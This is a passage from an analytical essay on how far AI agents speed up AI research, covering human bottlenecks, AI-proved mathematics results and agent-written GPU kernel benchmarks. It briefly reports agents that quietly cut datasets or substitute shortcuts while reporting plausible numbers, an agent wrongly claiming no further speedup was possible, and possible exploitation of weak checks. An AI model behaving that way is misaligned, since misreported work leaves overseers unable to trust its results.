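If f is 5% and agents are ten times as fast as people, S is about 7. With infinitely fast agents, it is 20. Agents with no research judgement would therefore produce very large gains, which is the most persuasive part of the case.

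But 20 is a ceiling, so "compounding" is too strong a word. Once agents do their share almost instantly, making them faster changes little. For growth to keep compounding, people would have to make decisions faster, or each decision would have to achieve more. Favaro and Clark themselves cite Amdahl's law and report two early signs of it at Anthropic. Human code review became a bottleneck, and employees working with Claude now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue.

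The share f can also grow, because someone has to read and judge what the agents produce. Lambert thinks that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but that few people get more out of 30 or 40. He says hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

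According to OpenAI's own figures, people do much more than set direction. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose between January and July, so this reliance on people may be temporary. Even so, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

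Two METR researchers who worked with economists on models of this feedback are less sure that any bottleneck will hold. Their July note (METR, 2026) lists data, compute and experiments among the things that could keep an acceleration from lasting, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The relationship they are least certain about is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. The fallback argument therefore supports a large one-off gain better than continuing acceleration, which probably requires agents to take over some of the judgement too.

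### Can cheap engineering help people find new paradigms?

In a hybrid view, people still have the large ideas but find them sooner because agents can test each one quickly and cheaply. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel makes a version of this argument in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026). He describes giving a Gemini model a set of experiments that would have taken him or a student a day or two. The model wrote and debugged the code and launched the jobs in fifteen minutes, for less than a dollar. In the past, someone who had spent a year on a project with middling results would understandably publish them anyway. If agents do most of the work, Raffel argues, researchers can explore more ideas in parallel and hold out for an important one, provided they have the compute.

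Raffel is writing about important papers in general, but the reasoning also applies to paradigms. Suppose one odd idea in a thousand could start a new paradigm. A group that tests 20 odd ideas a year has about a 2% chance of including one that could, and testing 400 raises the chance to about 33%. These figures are invented, but they show how more attempts could make up for a very low success rate.

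The group also has to recognise the good idea from its results, which is harder when the existing method is already highly tuned. Llion Jones, a co-author of the original Transformer paper and now chief technology officer of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, warned about the Transformer's dominance in an October 2025 talk reported by VentureBeat. He said that the power and flexibility of current technology had "stopped us from looking for better". He recalled that researchers were endlessly tweaking recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, just before the Transformer appeared, and that most of that work soon seemed irrelevant. In remarks published by MUFG, a Japanese banking group, he says that work on the Transformer still has enormous value, but that a breakthrough could get the field to its goal far more efficiently.

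Jones is talking mainly about money, pressure and attention, but the problem also has a technical side. In the earlier scaling example, a new method started 10% behind and caught up at about 14,000 times the compute of the small test. If the older method is the Transformer, and agents cut its loss by another 5% while nobody tunes the new method, the crossover moves to (1.1/0.95)^100, or about 2.3 million times. Improving the Transformer therefore makes a promising new method look worse by comparison. If the tests miss 19 good ideas out of 20, the group running 400 of them is back to a 2% chance.

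Agents could tune the new design too, and in this example an equal improvement would bring the crossover back to 14,000. This is the best reply to the hybrid view, because unusual designs have often needed a lot of engineering before anyone could judge them fairly. Brown reports that moving Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but this year Claude Mythos got it running on AMD's chips in three days and ported or wrote nearly all the kernels. Similar help with a new architecture would remove much of the Transformer's head start, but developers would still have to pay for the large training runs that show whether the new design scales better.

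Researchers would also have to use the agents for odd ideas, and there is some evidence that AI narrows research instead. Monperrus cites a *Nature* paper which found that scientists' adoption of AI shrank the range of topics they collectively studied by 4.63%. He also cites a 2026 paper by Tang and Yang that found a similar narrowing in a single research agent's searches. The first effect is small and concerns AI in science generally, so it is only weak evidence about coding agents. Monperrus also describes agents that quietly cut down a dataset or replace a failed component with a shortcut, then report plausible numbers. Such errors are easier to catch in a familiar method, where people know roughly what result to expect.

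Jones's remedy is to give researchers freedom. When a Sakana employee proposed an unusual network with brain-like synchronisation, Jones gave him a week to explore it, and the work later earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Agents could make such a week far more productive. But at a company like Anthropic, which already has more ideas than it can pursue, an unusual idea has to compete for chips with improvements that could go into the next model.

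## The view that invention is a skill AI is now acquiring

In early 2026 Terence Tao found that AI tools could try every standard technique on a mathematical problem but did not invent a new one when those failed. By the end of November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled the two best-known open problems in optimisation. Some people conclude that invention is a skill like arithmetic or programming, which models lack at first and then acquire. If they are right, we can infer little about next year's models from the poor ideas that Karpathy got from his agents in February.

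Most of the support for this view comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, so its relevance to AI research depends on how similar AI research is to those fields.

### The autumn of 2026

On August 28, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Within 88 hours, the agents had proved that the equations sometimes break down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports that in October the company released 722 papers of AI-created solutions in one day.

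Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, was ready the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that the same announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

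On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI proved the same 1979 conjecture of Leslie Valiant's within hours of each other. It concerns the permanent, which adds up products of a matrix's entries as the determinant does, but without the minus signs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that computers can find the determinant quickly, and that the proofs rule out a similarly quick method for the permanent. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic showed that computing an n × n permanent takes at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, and OpenAI got the slightly weaker exponent 5/4. Luck is a less likely explanation because two companies' systems solved the same famous problem.

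### Linear programming

Linear programming means finding the best values for a set of quantities under limits expressed as linear inequalities. A factory owner might use it to work out how much of each product to make for the highest profit with the steel and labour available. The task is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, where x holds d unknown quantities and A has n rows, one for each limit. The permitted values of x usually form a polyhedron, a flat-sided solid in d dimensions, and at least one of its corners is a best choice. The simplex method, the classic algorithm, moves from corner to corner along the edges, while interior-point methods move through the inside of the polyhedron.

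Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that Khachiyan's work on a third approach, the ellipsoid method, had shown that linear programming takes weakly polynomial time. The running time is at most a polynomial in n, d and L, where L is the number of bits needed to write down A, b and c. A strongly polynomial algorithm meets a stricter condition, because its number of arithmetic steps must be at most a polynomial in n and d alone. School-style elimination for n linear equations meets this condition, since it takes about n³ steps whether the coefficients have two digits or two hundred. With the ellipsoid method, longer numbers make each step slower and also raise the limit on the number of steps.

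Stephen Smale included finding a strongly polynomial algorithm in his list of mathematical problems for the next century. Both obvious candidates had run into problems. Bounds for interior-point methods depended on L or on how sensitive a problem was to small changes in its numbers. *Interior Point Methods Are Not Worse than Simplex* describes a method whose bound doesn't depend on the numbers but is exponential. Allamigeon, Gaubert and Vandame had already shown in 2022 that no interior-point method of the standard type could be strongly polynomial.

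For the simplex method, it wasn't even clear that a short walk always exists. Warren Hirsch asked early on whether n − d steps are always enough to get from any corner to any other. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that they are not, with a polyhedron that can require 1.05(n − d) steps. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows the number of steps to be any fixed polynomial in n and d, remained open. Huiberts writes that most researchers would not have bet on either answer. Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, but it did not settle the question.

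On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released papers that answered both questions. One disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing polyhedra in which the shortest walk between some pairs of corners grows faster than any polynomial. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't run in polynomial time. The other paper gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Kalai (2026) writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* that OpenAI also solved the problem from his other online collaboration, about families of sets called sunflowers.

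The negative results show that no amount of tuning could have made the edge-following simplex method or a standard interior-point method strongly polynomial. The new algorithm had to approach the best corner in another way, or change one of those methods enough that the proof against it no longer applied. The algorithm is therefore a counterexample to the claim that AI only improves what exists, at least if improving means adjusting a known method.

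Human researchers had come fairly close. In February 2026 Natura, in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, proved that walks become short if the steps can leave the edges and follow a larger set of directions, called circuits. For a problem with m equations, O(m² log m) such steps are enough, however long the numbers are. This proves that a short path exists but doesn't provide a fast way to find it. Kalai reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study OpenAI's results, which should help experts judge how much of the new work has precedents in earlier research.

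It is also unclear how much people contributed. OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the model's instructions or the amount of human steering behind the Hirsch disproof, as Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. The steering matters because a researcher who suggested the right approach would have supplied part of the invention.

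### How new were the ideas?

A result about colouring the plane is a better place to look for a new idea, because *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) separates what was new in it from what was old. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out 4 with a network of 1,581 points, which others later reduced to 509.

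OpenAI's proof ruling out 5 uses measurable colourings, whose regions are regular enough to have an area. It shows that if any 5-colouring existed, a weak form of measurable 5-colouring would exist too, and then that no such colouring does. Measurable colourings were a known topic, but using them to reach a conclusion about all colourings was new. When Gasarch first heard of the result, he assumed that the model had searched cleverly for a larger network. He concludes that searching had reached its limits and that OpenAI found the new approach the problem needed. Tao had not seen AI find such an approach earlier in the year.

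Some successes required less originality. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved a 50-year-old problem in under an hour, the mathematician Thomas Bloom traced the main ideas back at least to a 1983 paper. Bloom suspected that a person would have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations, The Decoder reported. In a dispute over credit for the Navier-Stokes proof, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American.

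Tao had also complained that the tools could jump but couldn't grab a handhold and keep climbing. Some of the autumn's results look more like climbing. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and researchers had lowered the best known upper bound on ω by less than 0.005 since 1990. In August 2026 Google DeepMind lowered it to just below 2.3712, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. In late November OpenAI proved a matching lower bound for arithmetic circuits, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Its author had expected either a better algorithm or a long wait, and had never considered that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal.

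Work on stochastic games, in which two players take turns and chance also plays a part, followed a similar course. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an algorithm from early October whose running time was slightly worse than polynomial, and Kalai reports a polynomial-time one seven weeks later. The dates alone don't prove that the later work used the earlier.

### Why Patel changed his mind

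For a year and a half, Dwarkesh Patel had argued that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But on November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought this could plausibly happen as early as 2027.

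Part of his evidence came from AI companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the speed of progress in mathematics impressed him more. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later they solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Two years before the essay, he had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models with so much knowledge of so many fields didn't connect ideas to make discoveries, which they were now doing regularly.

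The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics. He sees "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does.

This reply makes Patel's forecast easier to defend, but only by giving up much of the claim that AI is learning to invent. If AI can transform its own field without asking powerful questions, Patel is relying largely on the argument that steady improvement is enough. The stronger claim, that AI will soon find paradigms as well as proofs, depends on the trend in AI's abilities. That trend is impressive, and AI has overcome several supposedly lasting limits within a year or two. But people posed every famous problem on the autumn's list, so the list is little help in judging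 whether AI is getting better at choosing questions.

### Erdil's lower odds

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a more cautious forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel hosted on November 27 (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. The median forecast for full automation was 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of such an explosion at over 50%.

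They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed but better AI uses it more efficiently to make still better AI. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027 unless the companies slow down substantially. He expects that weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. Overcoming them would probably take new learning methods, so his forecast depends more directly on invention than Patel's.

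Erdil still expects rapid progress, including AI that by the end of 2027 can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone can accept what happened in mathematics and still doubt that the same will happen in AI research with a fixed supply of chips.

### From proofs to learning methods

Mathematical results are easier to check than new learning methods. Lean can verify a complete formal proof without any experiment, and the theorem still holds when someone tries it on a larger case. Researchers have to test a new learning method by training models with it, and, as with Muon, a good result on small models may not hold for larger ones. The linear programming algorithm has a proved bound for every n and d, but nobody has a comparable theorem about how a new network design will perform with a thousand times more compute.

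Patel's side can answer that machine learning gives more feedback on partial progress than mathematics does. A proof with one missing step fails the check, and the failure may not show how close it came, whereas a careful enough experiment can detect a training change that lowers the loss by only 1%. Agents can therefore collect small gains without waiting for a complete breakthrough. This answer is strong for improvements to the training recipe but weaker for ideas that perform badly until they are developed.

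The plane-colouring proof suggests that models can cope with some delay between a step and its reward. Restating the question in terms of measurable colourings did not by itself rule out any colourings, so a score that counted only finished results would not have rewarded that step. The model took it anyway, which weakens the argument that AI can find only what an immediate score rewards. But checking the finished proof took no large experiment. An agent with an equally indirect idea about learning might need weeks on thousands of chips to find out whether it had worked.

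Persistence also takes more compute in machine learning. If all 10,000 Navier-Stokes agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, about a century for a single agent running day and night. They needed chips mainly to reason. The same number of agents doing AI research would also need chips to test their ideas by training models, so experiment compute could limit them long before they ran out of ideas. Results in mathematics can't show how severe that limit is, which is one reason to take Erdil's lower odds seriously.

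A mathematical conjecture also specifies exactly what to prove, whereas nobody can specify the next paradigm in advance. This difference is smaller than it seems, because "reach a lower loss with the same compute" is a precise goal, even though it gives no hint about where to look. Lowering ω was an open-ended goal of the same kind, and OpenAI's model made far more progress on it than people had in decades.

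Progress on a theoretical measure may have little practical value. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the arithmetic in training a Transformer, but ω describes only how the work grows as matrices get larger, so a record-low ω may not speed up multiplication at the sizes chips actually handle. The Hirsch disproof is an extreme case, since Huiberts cites an AI-supplied estimate that its smallest polyhedron has 10^(10^19) dimensions. She adds that real simplex software slightly perturbs the problem, and that she and her colleagues had already proved that such methods run in polynomial time. In *Galactus the Devourer* (2026), Ben Recht complains that complexity theorists solve the puzzles their models create and forget the problem they started with. AI companies can avoid this by measuring real training runs, but then they lose the quick, certain check that helped AI so much in mathematics.

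The analogy works best for paradigms that resemble the Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because many had already seen that attention could carry information across long texts and make training more parallel. AI is now good at connecting known ideas in mathematics, and a short test would have revealed the Transformer's value. Douglas has the benefit of hindsight, since a researcher in 2015 also had many other combinations to try. But an agent that could test hundreds of them might well have found this one. Deep learning would have been much harder to find this way because it produced poor results for years.

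## How much faster AI agents make existing AI code run

Making existing code faster avoids most of the difficulties of finding a new learning method, because a program can score each attempt within seconds. Coding agents have their clearest record in this kind of performance engineering, which speeds up code without changing its output.

Reported gains range from a kernel over a thousand times as fast as the code it replaced to a 1% cut in the training time of Google's Gemini models. They differ so much because the old code varied in quality and in how much of the total running time it took up.

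### How an agent optimises a kernel

An agent usually starts from slow code that gives correct answers, often written in PyTorch, a popular library for machine learning. It rewrites the kernel, typically in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. Each new version then goes through the same cycle before the agent revises it:

1. A compiler turns the code into instructions for the chip, or reports errors.
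2. A test program runs the old and new kernels on the same inputs and compares the outputs, allowing for small differences in rounding.
3. If the outputs match, the program runs the new kernel many times and measures how long it takes.
4. A profiler, which records what the chip is doing, can show whether the kernel spends its time on arithmetic or on waiting for memory.

Agents spend most of their time testing the code. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) timed a 40-round run at NVIDIA. The language model took about 21% of the time, and compiling, running and profiling the code took the other 79%.

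A profiler describes only the current version, so it can't tell the agent whether a different design would be much faster. Engineers estimate that with the roofline model, which gives the highest speed P that a kernel can reach:

P = min(F, B × I).

A kernel can run no faster than the lower of two limits: the chip's peak arithmetic speed (F), or the speed of its main memory (B) times the number of operations the kernel does for each byte it moves (I). NVIDIA's B300 GPU can do 75 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and move 7.7 trillion bytes a second, so a kernel needs about ten operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. A program that repeatedly averages each point of a grid with its neighbours does only 0.625. Memory therefore limits it to about 4.8 trillion operations a second, or 6% of the chip's peak, and it would run faster if it moved less data.

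### AlphaEvolve

An agent that always works on the latest version of the code can get stuck when small changes stop helping. Evolutionary search reduces this risk by keeping many versions. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and a way to score programs automatically. The system selects earlier programs from a database to include in a prompt, and two Gemini models propose changes. Flash, the faster model, covers a wide range of ideas, and Pro, the more powerful one, adds deeper suggestions. Evaluators check, run and score each new program, and the system adds it to the database. An evolutionary algorithm decides which stored programs to use in later prompts, favouring the most promising.

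Keeping inferior versions can help an automated search, at least when each test takes little time, because the search can develop designs that start out worse. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from Amazon that archives every correct kernel and has a language model choose which one to develop next. On one problem, the best line of descent went from 6.25 to 27.36 times the speed of the starting baseline in 270 steps. In 76 of those steps, the kernel got slower or stayed about the same.

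Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its own infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports four main gains:

- A matrix multiplication kernel used in Gemini became 23% faster because AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large multiplications into pieces. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- One version of the FlashAttention kernel became up to 32.5% faster. AlphaEvolve edited low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler.
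- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.
- AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip.

All four leave the results of the computation unchanged. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. (It discovered a new way to multiply small matrices too, but that is a different kind of achievement.)

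By May 2026 Google was regularly using the system to design its next chips. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary writes to storage in Spanner, a Google database, by 20%. Among outside customers, the software company Schrödinger used it to train and run models of molecular forces about four times as fast. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a large Transformer, but the model's quality also improved, so at least part of that work went beyond performance engineering.

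### What a faster kernel saves

Amdahl's law explains how a kernel can become 23% faster while training time falls by only 1%. If the kernel takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the fraction of time saved is

f(1 − 1/s).

Here f is the share of the time that gets faster, whereas in the earlier example of a researcher directing agents it was the share that stayed the same. With s = 1.23, the expression in brackets is about 0.187. The saving was 0.01, so f is 0.01/0.187, or about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

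The same formula applies to FlashAttention. If attention took up 10% of a model's running time, making attention 32.5% faster would cut the total running time by about 2.5%. Attention's share varies with the model and the length of the text, so a company can't predict its savings from the kernel's speedup alone.

Larger gains require agents to improve many kernels. If they made the code that takes up 80% of training time run 1.23 times as fast, training would take about 15% less time.

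A 1% saving is still worth having at Google's scale. It shortens a hundred-day training run by a day, and the company can reuse the better kernel in later runs. But it is much smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold speedups that people often quote for individual kernels.

### How close agents get to the hardware limit

A speedup depends on the old code, so the distance from the roofline limit is a more stable measure. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in November to compare 28 models. Each model was given 30 programs in ordinary C and asked for CUDA versions that would run on a B300. The programs come from PolyBench, a standard collection that includes linear algebra, shortest paths and grid simulations. They are closer to scientific software than to Transformer code.

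The agents had no budget limit or internet access and could not see the final tests. Zhang and colleagues divided the speed of each correct kernel by its roofline limit, then took the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n results). A few very large results affect this mean less than they would an ordinary average.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon reached 198% of the limit and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 156%. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Kimi K3, reached 32%, and OpenAI's models ranged from 7% to 41%. Differences in working time may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's models averaged 6 to 23 minutes per kernel and the four large Claude models averaged two to six hours. Each model also ran in only one agent program, so its score depends partly on that program.

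A kernel can exceed 100% because the limit applies to the original algorithm and number format. Agents kept the algorithm but beat the limit in 103 cases. In 66 of these, they moved work to units of the chip that process shorter numbers much faster. To preserve accuracy in a matrix multiplication, for example, a kernel can split each 32-bit number into shorter pieces, multiply the pieces and combine the results. The other 37 were grid simulations, where the kernels kept data in fast memory for several time steps instead of writing it out after each one, much as FlashAttention avoids writing out its scores.

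Agents changed the algorithm itself in only 19 of the 840 attempts, on six of the 30 programs. Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each changed five algorithms, Claude Fable 5.2 changed three, and the open-weight models changed none.

Fourteen of these solutions replaced many steps of a simulation with a single calculation. Suppose each step multiplies the values on the grid, w, by the same matrix A, so that n steps give Aⁿw. If A can take the form SΛS⁻¹, where Λ has numbers only on its diagonal, then

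Aⁿ = SΛⁿS⁻¹.

The program finds Λⁿ by raising each number on the diagonal to the power n, so it can compute the final state directly, with an amount of work that hardly depends on the number of steps. Gemini 4 Neon used a shortcut of this kind to run one program at 201 times the roofline limit.

Computer scientists had already published the approach for simulations that use a fixed formula at each step. One PolyBench program instead has to solve a system of equations at each step. Eight solutions skipped the steps in that program too, and Zhang and colleagues found no earlier use of the idea for that type of simulation. Agents may therefore have found a technique new to the field while trying only to make code faster.

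Such a change may not preserve all the output people need from the program. The benchmark compared only the final state, but some real simulations need every state along the way. In a three-dimensional example, Neon's shortcut was faster than the fastest conventional code only when it could skip at least 256 steps at once.

These few cases also affect the ranking. On the 24 programs where no model changed the algorithm, Opus 5.5 came first with 161% of the limit, and Neon fell to 136%. Each model attempted each program only once, and at least 653 of the 840 solutions contained the program's name, so many models probably recognised the benchmark. Their scores may overstate how well they can speed up unfamiliar code.

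Profilers were less useful than their place in the cycle suggests. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models access to profilers, but most rarely used them. In the 63 comparisons where an agent ran a profiler, 23 kernels became more than 10% faster and 22 became more than 10% slower.

### Kernels for AI models

In 2025, language models often struggled to write code that ran faster than standard software. KernelBench, a benchmark from that year, has 250 problems in which a model must replace PyTorch code with something faster. According to Hari and colleagues, KernelBench found that generated CUDA often failed to beat PyTorch's own compiler. AlgoTune, also from 2025, tested agents on numerical programs. The agents mostly made surface-level changes instead of finding better algorithms.

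Part of the difficulty was writing valid low-level code. Hari and colleagues gave 59 KernelBench problems to GPT-5-mini, a small model, and ran its code on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. When the model wrote CUDA directly, its code ran at 0.40 times the speed of PyTorch. A compact programming language that handled the details raised this to 1.27 times, and advice based on the hardware limit raised it to 1.56. The model could evidently find some useful optimisations but had trouble implementing them.

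Agents have since become competitive with specialists on kernels that large language models use. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents write three kernels for designs from DeepSeek on an NVIDIA B200. One agent planned, several wrote and tested code in parallel, one merged the best results, and one searched the web when the coding agents were stuck. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens, and people neither wrote nor edited any CUDA.

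The agents' mixture-of-experts kernel ran 92.68 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. In an official contest, it ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of specialised kernels for running language models. The best kernel in the contest's track for agents with human help ran 1.68 times as fast. The 1.71 figure is more useful than the 92.68 figure to a company that already runs such a library.

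Tests on a wider range of tasks support this. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agents on 196 tasks on AMD's MI300X GPU. Speedups were smallest for existing kernels in Triton, a higher-level GPU language, most of them from vLLM, popular software for running language models. The best agent made these kernels only 1.31 times as fast on average (geometric mean) and doubled the speed of about one in ten. Speedups reached 3.31 times on kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, but a language model had helped write the starting versions. When agents replaced plain PyTorch with new HIP code, the best speedup was 4.64 times. All agents had a one-hour limit and a target of three versions, so longer searches might have done better.

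Attention kernels are a demanding test because experts have been improving them for years. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to write attention kernels for two generations of NVIDIA chips. The new kernel was 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on the H200, and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on the B200. The lead shrank to 1.10 times on the H200 and 1.07 times on the B200 against the fastest existing kernel for each case, including those in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. These margins are small, but impressive for code that was already so carefully tuned. The new kernels cover only the forward pass, so training would also need a backward pass.

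People helped considerably by asking questions. Oliaro and colleagues first built an agent that worked alone, with a profiler, retrieved documentation and a memory of earlier lessons. After 133 steps and about 62 hours, it had reached only half the speed of FlashAttention-3. It had recorded limits in its notes as definitive, although FlashAttention-3 did not face them, and it carried those conclusions into later sessions. A more freely organised agent, with a person questioning its assumptions, reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same 26 tests in the same week.

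In one case, the second agent claimed that it could not make the code any faster. When the person challenged this, the agent measured the time spent outside the kernel and found an unnecessary operation that took 2 to 5 microseconds on every call. Removing it helped raise the average from 1.02 to 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. The agent could have made this measurement earlier. The comparison doesn't prove how much the questions contributed, because each system was run only once and the questioned agent had spent the previous two days on a related kernel. But Luo and colleagues also found that agents kept making small adjustments after progress had stopped, and that people needed to push them towards larger changes.

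The broadest result comes from Qu and colleagues at Amazon, whose search for faster kernels ran without people choosing which kernels to build on or which directions to explore. On 209 problems from SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark for the B200 GPU, their kernels were 4.40 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch baseline. Kernels could still get much faster before reaching the hardware limit, which is about 10 times the baseline's speed on the two main groups of problems. Amazon's kernels averaged 4.04 and 3.62 times on those groups. On a third group, which uses shorter number formats, the limit was about 38 times and Amazon's kernels reached 9.19.

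### Speeding up a whole training program

Complete programs are harder to test than single kernels, but Anthropic has tested each new model on a small one. It gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52x by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

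The 52-fold speedup was possible only because almost all of the starting code had room for improvement. Any parts left unimproved could have taken at most 1/52 of the original running time, or less than 2%. A company's real training code is unlikely to be that inefficient, so Google's 1% saving is a better guide to how much time one improved kernel can save there.

The growth in the speedup, from 3 times to 52 times, is more informative than the final number. Anthropic describes the test as the same each time, so a slow original program can't explain the growth. The agents must have become much better at finding improvements, unless the later ones were exploiting weaknesses in the checks.

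Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports from the system card, Anthropic's technical report on its models, that the next-generation Mythos 5 reached a 69.61-fold speedup in June. Compared with the earlier 52-fold speedup, this cuts the remaining running time by about a quarter. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay about an earlier model, mentions a 427-fold speedup by Claude Opus 4.6 with an experimental set of tools. That figure isn't comparable with the 52-fold result, because on its scale a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of expert work.

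High scores on this task don't mean that Claude can replace the people who do AI research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that Mythos 5.1 "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Their jobs include many tasks that, unlike this one, don't have a fixed goal and a timed result.

### Why reported speedups can mislead

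Comparing against a weak baseline is the simplest way to get a large speedup figure. The results below compare similar or identical agent-written kernels with more than one baseline.

| Kernels | Weaker comparison | Stronger comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 92.68× PyTorch | 1.71× FlashInfer |
| Qu and colleagues, 209 problems | 11.2× PyTorch's standard compiler | 4.47× optimised PyTorch |
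| Oliaro and colleagues, H200 | 1.16× FlashAttention-3 | 1.10× fastest available |
| Oliaro and colleagues, B200 | 1.46× FlashAttention-4 | 1.07× fastest available |

The Amazon figures are from November 10, one day before the 4.40 result. Part of the difference arose because Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than those on the official site, which made its kernels look about 1.19 times faster. The weaker baseline accounted for a further factor of about 2.11.

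Some baselines do work that the task doesn't require. One of Luo and colleagues' kernels picks out the 2,048 most relevant tokens in a text. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the answer includes all of them, so the new kernel skips the scoring, while the PyTorch baseline still calculates the scores. In the 69 of 128 test cases with texts this short, the new kernel was between 477 and 5,366 times as fast as the baseline. For longer texts, it was 107 to 756 times as fast. The shortcut is legitimate, but the overall figure of 1,101 times depends heavily on the mix of short and long texts.

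Ordinary averages can also overstate speedups. If three kernels don't improve and a fourth becomes ten times as fast, the ordinary average is 3.25 times and the geometric mean is about 1.8. In AgentKernelArena, one agent's speedup on HIP kernels was 6.69 times by the ordinary average and 3.31 by the geometric mean.

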